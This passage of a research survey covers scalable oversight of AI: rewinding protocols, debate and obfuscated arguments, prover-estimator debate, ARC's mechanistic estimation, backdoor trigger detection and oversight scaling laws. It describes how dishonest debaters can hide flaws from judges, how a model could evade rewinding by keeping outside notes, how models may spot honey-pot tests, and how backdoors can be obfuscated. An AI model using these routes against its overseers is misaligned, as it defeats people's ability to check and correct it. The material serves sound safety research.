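| 2²⁴ | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 times as long |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times as long |

The overseer became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million oracle queries. This comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage, because the classifier's answers were stored in a table and took almost no time to look up. If each answer required a lawyer or a large model, the overseer would save time on much smaller computations. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation on the larger computations, but that factor would also shrink with a slower oracle.

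However, an overseer could have estimated these majorities without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the protocol is needed when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, neither of which happened here. They also picked images for which the computation was robust. The prover was an ordinary program that followed the rules, so the experiment measures how much work the protocol takes and does not show how a language model would behave as the prover.

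A second experiment used Flock, a recent system for proving that someone has computed a hash function correctly. Flock normally relies on cryptographic commitments, which Guan and colleagues replaced with rewinding. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest instance.

Part of this gain comes from a lower security setting. Flock is designed for 128 bits of security because a prover that works alone can keep trying false proofs until one passes. A model under the overseer's control gets only one attempt per check, so the researchers considered 40 bits enough, which is an error probability of about one in a trillion. The result shows that rewinding can reduce the computation needed to produce proofs. It does not test whether rewinding can verify human judgement, because this computation had no oracle.

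### Which tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption for tasks that depend on human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that a handful of different answers would change is not very meaningful. They also suggest making a task robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

Asking more lawyers about each clause does little for the client who needs all 300 clauses to be reasonable. Suppose the procedure asks 101 lawyers about each clause, and they all agree. Out of 30,300 answers, 51 false ones about a single clause would be enough to change the result, so the procedure is robust only if fewer than about 0.17% of all answers are false. The overseer needs about 2,800 checks to keep the risk of error to 1%, while asking one lawyer about every clause would take only 300 questions.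 Adding more lawyers keeps the threshold at about one in 600, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number of false answers needed to change the result.

Guan and colleagues' example of checking a company's records for violations of the law may have the same problem, because one email can be enough to prove a violation. If the procedure uses a separate question for each page, changing the answer for the page with that email changes the output.

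Averages, votes with a clear margin and overall scores are more likely to be robust. If 60% of a contract's clauses favour the client, nearly 10% of the verdicts would have to change to reverse the majority. But an overseer can often estimate simple averages by sampling, as with the MNIST images. The protocols are most useful for procedures between these extremes, which combine many judgements in a complicated way but do not depend on any small group of them. Chen and colleagues list identifying realistic oversight tasks of this kind as an open problem.

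As in debate, the honest model has to predict people's verdicts if collecting them all is impractical. In the published protocols, the overseer rejects the claim if any sampled answer is wrong. A model that predicts 99.9% of verdicts correctly would then fail at least one of 460 checks about 37% of the time, even though its errors are too few to affect a result that is robust to errors in 1% of the answers. The overseer could instead take a larger sample and tolerate a few mismatches. With 2,000 checks and up to eight mismatches allowed, it would reject this model less than 0.1% of the time and miss a wrong result about 0.2% of the time.

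### What the overseer has to control and describe

Preprocessing requires the overseer, or someone it trusts, to read the entire description of the computation once. For a single contract, this could take as long as running the computation, although the overseer would still need to ask lawyers fewer questions. During training, a developer might apply the same procedure to 100,000 contracts, so the preprocessing time per contract would be small. Preprocessing is unnecessary if the computation has a short description, for example because it repeats the same block many times.

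Rewinding gives no protection if the model can keep notes elsewhere. A model that works as an agent may be able to keep them in files, web pages or other programs, and people can also serve as memory. The theorem treats the oracle as a fixed function whose answers don't depend on earlier questions, but a lawyer remembers what the model asked. If the model can write to that lawyer after a rewind, it may learn from the reply what happened before. One solution is to let the model ask all its questions while it makes the record, and then to cut off its outside access before the overseer saves the state.

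The experiments leave out the overhead of saving and restoring the model's state. With a real model, each restore requires copying that state, and the overseer restores it before every query to the record.

All these protocols also need a description of the computation. They can therefore verify that a given checking procedure approves a draft contract, but not that the procedure covers everything the client cares about.

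### Verifying answers about secret data

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) consider an overseer that is not allowed to see the data behind an answer. For example, an employer may need to know whether a model correctly judged someone fit to work at heights, but has no right to see that person's medical records. A proof is *zero knowledge* if the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

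Chiesa and colleagues prove that this is impossible for some computations with a random oracle, even when the overseer may do more work than the computation itself requires. Suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes 40 laboratory tests but keeps its structure secret. In a simplified mathematical version, there are 2⁴⁰ possible molecules, and each passes each test with probability 1/2, independently of everything else. The chance that no molecule passes all 40 tests is about 37%.

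A dishonest prover can pick a molecule at random, pretend it passed every test, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest prover. The overseer can expose the lie only by having the laboratory test that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. So any overseer that reliably catches the lie must also learn the secret structure when the prover is honest.

The result also holds for debate. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest debater knows it, the argument about the molecule still applies.

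The impossibility no longer holds if the oracle signs its answers. The laboratory would attach a digital signature to each test result, and the model could prove that it holds signed results supporting its claim without showing the results themselves. The overseer needs only the laboratory's public key to check the proof. If the hash functions are secure, this works for every computation with such an oracle, and checking the proof takes far less work than doing the computation.

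Signatures also give a single-prover method for tasks that are not robust, including the contract with one bad clause. The overseer doesn't need an honest opponent, but has to trust whoever signs the answers. The method saves the overseer's time but not the signer's, because the model can't forge signatures and so has to get a real answer to every question. That may be acceptable when the oracle is a database or a program on trusted hardware, but a lawyer serving as the oracle would have to sign a million verdicts for a procedure with a million questions.

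## Can an equally strong opponent always expose a false argument?

Debate protects a weak judge only if the honest side can point to where a false argument goes wrong. Doubly-efficient debate makes this possible by having Alice write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this is often impractical. A model may reach its answer through a short computation, while the version a person could follow has more steps than any model could write down. The debaters then have to break the claim into smaller ones and follow a single branch, and Bob has to pick the right branch without seeing the others.

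### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments from 2020 in which people debated physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning but also get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them. Even with cross-examination and other new rules, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could find. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false but not which step was wrong. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and as far as the researchers could tell, it could arise with every physics question they were studying.

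Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a very large number from a factoring challenge. The honest debater says it has smaller prime factors, because a fast test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims there is no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which could also factor the number. No polynomial-time method for factoring is known on ordinary computers.

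Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof of the test would be fairly easy to find, whereas a failure to find a factor means little. In the physics arguments, the honest debater had no such difference to point out, because the honest arguments were also long and depended on nearly every step. Some had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument laid out. At the points where a judge would have to decide, the two sides' probabilities were never further apart than about 100% and 96%.

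Such an argument takes little work to construct, as a recipe from formal logic shows. To defend a false claim *P*, Alice picks a statement *B* that neither debater can settle. She then claims *Q*, which is "if *B* then *P*", and also "if *Q* then *P*". Together these imply *P*. An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since *P* is false, exactly one of Alice's two claims is false, *Q* if *B* is true and the other if *B* is false. Alice can defend each claim in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false. To find it, Bob would have to settle ten statements that Alice chose because neither debater can settle them.

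Suppose Alice offers 1,000 claims that must all be true for the supply contract to be safe to sign, and one is false. Bob is sure that the contract is unsafe, perhaps because it resembles many that failed, but he can't tell which claim is false and can only give each a 99.9% chance of being true. A judge who checks one claim at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding the error, and would have to check 950 claims for a 95% chance.

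A dishonest Bob could say the same thing if all 1,000 claims were true. An argument with one false claim passes 100 random checks nine times out of ten. A judge who started at 50% and found no error in 100 claims should therefore put the probability that the argument is sound at only about 53%.

Making Bob as strong as Alice doesn't help, because Alice can't locate the error either. Reading Alice's internal activations would reveal at most that Alice was bluffing, which is information Bob already had. Alice needed hardly any computation to build the argument, but finding the error may take more computation than both models have.

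A reader suggested that Bob could start a separate debate about whether Alice's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that Bob's reasons might be hard to defend. An experienced physicist may feel that one way of setting up a problem will get messy, but be unable to prove it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

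This reduces what debate can achieve. With polynomial-time debaters, they conclude, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, the version of NP in which the verifier may use random choices. One debater could have proved roughly the same conclusions in writing. Debate then can't cover the larger classes PSPACE and NEXP.

### Estimates instead of refutations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob only estimates probabilities.

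1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice earns a small opening reward to the extent that Bob agrees with it.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's estimates. If the result suggests that Bob's previous estimate was wrong in the direction Alice named, Alice gains the difference. If it points the other way, Alice loses the difference.
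5. Alice picks the subclaim on which it thinks Bob is most mistaken, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. After *d* levels, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses the difference between this verdict and Bob's estimate.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. The rewards grow by a fixed factor ρ at each level, so if a lie by Bob is exposed late, Bob can still lose more than it gained earlier.

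Bob can defeat the argument without knowing where the flaw is. The 1,000 claims can be arranged in three levels, with the conclusion split into ten parts, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten again. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and says that exactly one of its ten parts is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so each part is 90% likely to be true. When Alice picks one of these parts, Bob gives each of its ten parts 99%, and at the next level down he gives each part 99.9%. These estimates are consistent at every level, so on average Alice earns nothing on the way down. At the bottom, Alice can say that 99.9% was too low, but Alice then gains 0.001 with probability 0.999 and loses 0.999 with probability 0.001, which averages to zero.

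### The stability condition

This strategy also works against some true arguments. Suppose all 1,000 claims are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. Alice is now certain to gain 0.001 at the bottom. But Bob's starting estimate of 0% denied her the opening reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1). With ρ = 4, that reward is about 0.004, which is more than she gains at the bottom, so Bob does better by lying.

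With ρ = 10, the opening reward is only 0.0001, and Bob loses more by lying than he saves. But an honest Alice then earns so little that training would need roughly a thousand debates to get a useful signal, and the developer might as well check all 1,000 claims.

The protocol therefore saves work only for arguments that tolerate small errors. Let *z* be the correct answers to the subclaims and *M* the rule that combines them into an answer to the main claim. The argument is ρ-*stable* if, for any random answers *z*′ in which each single answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

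P[*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)] ≤ ρ × ε.

This must hold for every ε and however the errors are correlated. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and a majority is enough to conclude that it does. Then at least a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, and ρ is 4. If all *q* subclaims have to be true, ρ is *q*. An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this.

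The theorem has a part for honest provers and a part for dishonest ones. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power Bob has. Conversely, for any strategy Alice chooses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits Alice's average reward to

*P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where *P* is the share of questions Alice answers correctly and η is an error that Bob can reduce with more computation. This limit holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable and obfuscated. If Bob adapts to whatever strategy Alice commits to, Alice therefore does best by answering nearly every question correctly, as long as stable arguments exist for nearly all of them. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

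### The work each side does

The person judges one claim per debate. Alice has to be able to answer its own subclaims correctly, and Bob does most of the computation. In the proof, Bob is a circuit of size O(*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η²) that can consult Alice at every gate, where *n* is the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as comparable to Alice's effort, which is true in the sense that the circuit's size is polynomial when *q* is fixed and the other factors are polynomial.

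If each claim rests on three true subclaims, any two of which would be enough, ρ is 1.5. With ten levels and η set to 1% of an honest Alice's reward, the bound is then about 10¹³ times the length of the question, ignoring constants. The whole argument has only 59,049 claims at the bottom, so checking them all would take far fewer model calls. Unless someone improves the bound, the protocol saves computation only for much longer arguments. The factor 2^(3*q*) also makes it impractical to combine 99 studies in one step, although large majorities are a natural source of stability.

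The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to find one. It constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting estimates that Alice could tell apart from the truth, which requires knowing the truth. A developer would have to hope that training finds an equally good Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice. AISI suspects that no efficient construction exists in general. It also lists as an open problem whether a protocol could work if the players had less computing power, since Bob currently needs more than Alice.

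### An opponent that only samples

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob works out how many of those answers would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, and Alice loses immediately if the argument is less stable than the agreed ρ allows. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, weighted toward the ones that matter most, and they continue until a person judges a single claim.

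If Alice's original answer is false, Bob catches it with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, whatever Alice does. This bound holds for every question, not just on average. The table shows how much the bound depends on stability when every claim rests on 99 subclaims.

| What the conclusion needs | Alice's answers | ρ | Chance of catching a false answer, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority | 66 of 99 true | About 4 | At least 1 in 64 |
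| A majority | 50 of 99 true | 50 | At least 1 in 125,000 |
| Every subclaim | All true | 99 | At least 1 in 970,299 |

In the top row, about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching a false answer, although the full argument has nearly a million claims at its lowest level.

Bob only has to work out how the subclaims combine to support the conclusion, not whether any of them is true. This is easy if they combine by majority vote but could be hard if the rule is complicated. For some stable arguments, a much weaker trusted model could therefore play Bob, and the debaters wouldn't need to be equally strong.

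Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better on unstable arguments if human judgement is an oracle. If all 1,000 claims must be true and each is a separate question for a person, an overseer needs at least 900 answers to be right 95% of the time. This count includes the questions Bob asks to find the flaw. A better protocol would have to use some structure in human judgement, or perhaps exploit Alice's computational limits, and nobody seems to have found a way to do either.

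### Do important arguments have this structure?

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough to check in this way. AISI, which helped develop prover-estimator debate, lists the related difficulty that most real computations have at least one unstable point. For instance, before collecting evidence about the supply contract, Alice has to interpret what the client wants. If she misinterprets it, all the evidence she then collects may be irrelevant.

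Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that instability makes their protocol less useful but not less safe. The protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. Alice needs only one stable argument for each answer, and training should favour stable arguments because unstable ones lose. Like Chen and colleagues, they distrust conclusions that a few mistaken human judgements could overturn. Mathematics is an exception, since one false step invalidates a proof, but there the debaters could supply proofs in Lean and debate only the claims that rest on evidence.

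The reply is convincing about individual false arguments, but less so about what the model learns. If Alice can't earn the honest reward for a question, it has little reason to answer correctly. AISI notes that the theorems guarantee nothing for problems that debate can't solve, where the debate "could output anything". The developer would at least see that something was wrong, because Alice's average reward would stay below the level the theorem predicts. In the original form of debate, by contrast, an obfuscated argument could simply win.

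Evidence can also look more robust than it is. Ten legal opinions that support clause 212 may all rely on the same court ruling, which makes them worth little more than one. AISI considers determining whether pieces of evidence are independent an open problem, especially when the model being checked has supplied them. Another of its open problems is showing that an argument needs less stability if the aim is only to prevent intentional mistakes, which are likely to do more harm than accidental ones.

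### What experiments have tested

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a set of long reading passages. Larger models judged the final claims. The main experiment used two copies of a Llama model with one billion weights. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% and its estimates didn't reliably improve. Alice's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion weights did no better.

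Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can teach, and argue that more scale alone wouldn't fix it. Their evidence for that is weak. In the debate they print from the three-billion-weight model, the subclaims have little to do with the claim they are meant to support, and Bob's estimates are all close to 50%. We can't judge from such a model whether the protocol works for one that breaks claims down coherently. They also trained Bob directly on the judges' answers instead of the protocol's rewards. They acknowledge that the result doesn't refute the theory and that they didn't test hidden flaws.

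Stronger models can learn from debate. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports training models on mathematics problems with known answers, using another model as the judge. When a model trained alone, the judge's scores for its answers kept rising while their actual accuracy peaked and then fell. Debate reduced this problem. But final accuracy doesn't show how often an honest debater knew that an argument was false but couldn't find the error.

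An experiment could measure that directly. It would use law or science questions whose answers the researchers know but which take long arguments to explain to a layperson. A model trained to hide its errors would defend a false answer, and an equally strong opponent would have to identify a false step. The researchers would then lengthen the arguments from ten steps to a thousand. If the opponent's success rate hardly fell, obfuscated arguments would be rare for questions of that kind. If it fell in proportion to the length, the opponent would only be guessing.

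The same questions could show how often stable arguments exist. A model would argue for the true answer, and researchers would look for the smallest set of subclaims whose failure would overturn the argument. They would also need to check whether subclaims presented as separate evidence share a source. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaw in their obfuscated arguments, and nobody seems to have published such a test since.

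## Can a model's behaviour be predicted without running it?

An overseer without enough compute to run a stronger model might still be able to predict what the model will do, if prediction takes less compute than execution. For some programs it does. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop takes about *n* steps, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same answer in three steps.

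The blog post *How to formalize the notion that a computation implicitly contains another one?* uses this example to ask whether such shortcuts exist in general. Its author suspects that an emulator that works for every program must repeat each program's steps in some form, but could not make this precise. One difficulty is that an emulator could encrypt its intermediate results, which makes it unclear whether it still contains the original steps. The time hierarchy theorem sets a lower bound on the number of steps a general predictor needs, but doesn't determine what those steps must be.

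The formula works because someone noticed a simple structure in the loop. Training also puts structure into a network, but nobody writes that structure down.

### An average and a single output

Suppose an overseer wants to know how often a contract-drafting model hides a clause that releases the supplier from its obligations. The overseer can run the model on 10,000 random requests and count the drafts that contain such a clause. This gives the rate to within about one percentage point, however many different requests are possible. A method that used the weights might need less computation than those 10,000 runs, because the answer only has to be approximately right.

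An overseer who knows that the rate is one in a thousand still knows little about whether the model will do this to a particular client, and the risk may be much higher for a client who words the request unusually. To answer for every request, the overseer would need to predict the model's exact behaviour, but the hierarchy theorem and Yudkowsky's argument about Deep Blue both suggest limits on such prediction.

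### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, works on the first question. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the group's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. According to this principle, for any kind of network, some method that analyses the weights can estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same computation.

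Let the network have weights θ and take two inputs, a context *c* and a random input *x*. For example, *c* could be the type of contract and *x* the other details of the request, with an output of 1 for a bad draft and 0 for a good one. Let μ(*c*) and *V*(*c*) be the average and variance of the output in context *c*, and let *T* be the time one run takes. According to the principle, there is an estimator *G* and, for any weights θ, an explanation π of the network's structure, with the following properties for every error tolerance ε.

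1. The explanation π is at most a constant factor longer than θ.
2. *G* takes O(*T*/ε²) time, about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
3. The mean over *c* of (*G* − μ(*c*))² is at most ε² times the mean over *c* of *V*(*c*). This is the squared error that 1/ε² random samples would give.
4. *G* is *mechanistic*.

For example, with ε = 0.01, the estimator is allowed as much time as 10,000 runs of the model, and it must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 sampled outputs.

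The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes *n*-bit inputs, a crude analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has information about only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs. This caution matters if the model can recognise tests. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that a highly intelligent system may not fall for "honey pots", situations that testers set up to tempt it into misbehaving.

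ARC uses many contexts because π could simply state the answer if there were only one average to estimate. With many contexts, π has to describe structure that helps with all of them. ARC requires accuracy only on average over *c*. If *c* could be any program and the network ran it, an estimator that was accurate for every *c* would have to analyse the worst possible program without any explanation of it.

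The principle would not by itself help an overseer that lacks the resources to run the model, since *G* may take as long as 1/ε² runs. Someone also has to find π. In a variant that ARC calls "train and explain", a second algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation as it goes, using about as much computation as the training itself. ARC considers this a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. A developer would have enough computation to do this, but a small outside overseer wouldn't.

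### One output in a billion

Predicting behaviour without running the model could save the most computation when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the drafting model hides the release in one contract in a billion. A million random requests have about a 0.1% chance of producing an example. If none appears, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate. The overseer would need three billion drafts for a 95% chance of seeing an example, and about 100 billion to estimate the rate to within 10%.

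Now suppose someone works out from the weights that the model hides the release only when three independent internal conditions hold at once, and that each holds for one request in a thousand. The same million requests will trigger each condition about 1,000 times, enough to estimate each rate to within about 3%. Multiplying the three rates gives one in a billion, with an error of about 5%, even though no test produced a bad contract. In ARC's version, each condition has a probability of one in a million, and about three million samples are enough to estimate the combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

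The estimate is only as reliable as the evidence that the three conditions are independent. If some phrase occurs in one request in ten million and triggers all three, the true rate is about 100 times the estimate, and a million tests would have only a 10% chance of including that phrase. The overseer therefore needs evidence from the model's weights that nothing links the conditions.

It also needs a detector that can identify bad contracts. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, which is again the problem of informed oversight.

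### Random networks

ARC's most complete results are for *multilayer perceptrons*, simple networks without attention. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to each result. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how ARC moved to such networks with random weights after methods that used a model's internals had outperformed naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

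For a single unit, the average output has an exact formula. Suppose a unit computes 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the sum is normal with standard deviation 5, and the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Sampling would take about 21,000 runs to estimate this average with a standard error of 1% of its value.

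In later layers the formula is no longer exact, because the inputs are correlated and no longer normal. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle this by tracking each layer's *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from normal. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants, up to some order *K*, from those of the layer before, using polynomials to approximate the ReLU. The means at the last layer are the estimate, obtained without running the network on any input.

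For a fixed number of layers and large width *n* (the number of units per layer), the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*. Wu and colleagues prove that the best version reaches a squared error of O(ε²) in O(*n*/ε²) steps, while sampling takes O(*n*²/ε²). The proof assumes polynomial functions in place of ReLU and a target ε² of at most about 1/*n*². At width 256 and ε² = 1/*n*², ignoring constants, estimating the average by sampling takes 65,536 runs, while the algorithm takes about as long as 256 runs. The crudest version, with *K* = 1, takes about as much compute as a single run but is much less accurate.

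Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks of width 256, using 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. The first three rows of the table come from these tests, and the last comes from a contest that ARC set up with the company AIcrowd.

| Hidden layers | Cumulant method compared with sampling for the same computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
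| 8 | Worse once *K* reaches 4 |
| 32 | Best contest entries mostly used variations of sampling |

Depth is a problem because errors build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)^*K* for *L* hidden layers. With *K* = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 would make that bound 512 times larger. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers made the second phase's networks wider and shallower (1,024 units and 16 layers) to make cumulant methods more competitive.

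The comparison also counts only arithmetic operations. In the current code, operations that make up a small fraction of the count take most of the running time, although Wu and colleagues expect better programming would fix this.

They also tested rare outputs in networks with four hidden layers, by estimating how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeded a threshold. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and sampling that many times does worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities down to about one in 570,000, and it beat all the other methods they tried down to nearly one in 57 million. The one-in-a-billion contract is about 18 times rarer than that.

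The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also has methods that compete with sampling for several other random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* lists counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas and computing permanents of random matrices.

ARC had hoped that a mechanistic estimator could always do strictly better than sampling. With *N* samples, the squared error is proportional to 1/*N*, so its sum over all *N* is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that several estimators have a finite sum, but that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle, which only requires a mechanistic estimator to match sampling,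 is still open.

### Trained networks

An overseer needs predictions about trained networks, for which the results are much weaker. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one, using their estimates in place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights.

Full explanations of trained networks exist only for tiny ones. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes models with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest that ARC studied closely has 432, and it could not fully explain that one. ARC needs explanations that an algorithm can read, even if people can't follow them, but it has no general method for producing these either. In *A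 Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, ARC acknowledges that it does not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice for an estimator.

The same post explains why analysing finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. As the post describes it, the technique would rewrite a program so that no polynomial-time observer could learn anything from the code beyond the program's inputs and outputs. If someone obfuscated a model's weights, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to record structure as it enters the weights during training.

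### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

The programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) depends on the idea that a network never does something very unlikely without a structural reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar informal principle for mathematics, that every apparently outrageous coincidence has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this principle into a formal conjecture in 2025.

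The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits*, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so one can run the circuit backwards. Let *C* be such a circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. *C* has property *P* if no input that ends in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have this property. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all possible inputs, each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

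The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* states that there is a polynomial-time verifier *V* that takes a circuit *C* and an advice string π, such that:

- for every *C* with property *P*, some π of polynomial length makes *V* accept; and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes *V* accept.

The advice doesn't have to prove that *C* has the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern has about a 37% chance of having the property. *V* therefore has to accept this structure as a good enough reason, even though most such circuits lack the property. *V* may make these mistakes as long as it rejects nearly all random circuits.

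If *V* had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most theorists believe these classes differ, but the weaker conjecture could be true even if they do.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. A refutation would be a major result, because it would show that NP and coNP differ, and so that P≠NP. If NP equalled coNP, a verifier could accept exactly the circuits with property *P*, and the conjecture would hold, given that nearly all random circuits lack the property. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, doesn't follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that,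 under an extra assumption, even a slightly weakened version implies much stronger versions.

A proof would be of limited use to an overseer because it would show only that short explanations exist for one kind of circuit. It would not show how to find them or whether they exist for the behaviour of trained networks. ARC says that if the conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

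### Recognising a trigger

An overseer that can't estimate how often a model misbehaves may still be able to recognise a dangerous input when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies this as a game. An attacker takes a function from a known class and changes its output on a secret input, the *trigger*, but almost nowhere else. The defender receives the altered function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, which gives the defender a chance.

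If the defender has unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning, which means working out a function in the class from examples of its outputs. A defender limited to polynomial time can defend any class that can be learned efficiently. It can also defend some classes not known to be efficiently learnable, such as polynomial-size decision trees, which reach an output through a branching series of simple questions. But it can't defend classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which include the class of all polynomial-size circuits if indistinguishability obfuscation exists.

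One pass of a neural network is in effect such a circuit, so no efficient defence would work for every network. The result concerns an attacker who deliberately obfuscates the network, and ordinary training may not hide anything as well. A developer can also keep a record of how the weights changed during training. An overseer that receives only the finished weights lacks this record and has to assume that nobody obfuscated them.

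## How well does weak oversight work as the gap widens?

Theorems about oversight mostly assume an ideal overseer. Only experiments can show how often a real one succeeds, and how quickly its success rate falls as the model it oversees gets stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) by treating oversight as a game. The overseer wins if it catches or prevents some misbehaviour, and the model it oversees wins if it gets away with it.

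### Rating both players

The researchers rate the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the other model's rating is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of the time against an opponent with the same rating, 36% against one rated 100 points higher, and 9% against one rated 400 points higher. Each model has two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent, because it may be better at catching others than at avoiding detection. The researchers had every overseer play every opponent and chose the ratings that best fitted the results.

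They also needed a measure of general ability, for which they used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Their curve relates a model's general rating *g* to its rating *E* in a particular game:

*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + α × [ReLU(*g* − *g*₁) − ReLU(*g* − *g*₂)],

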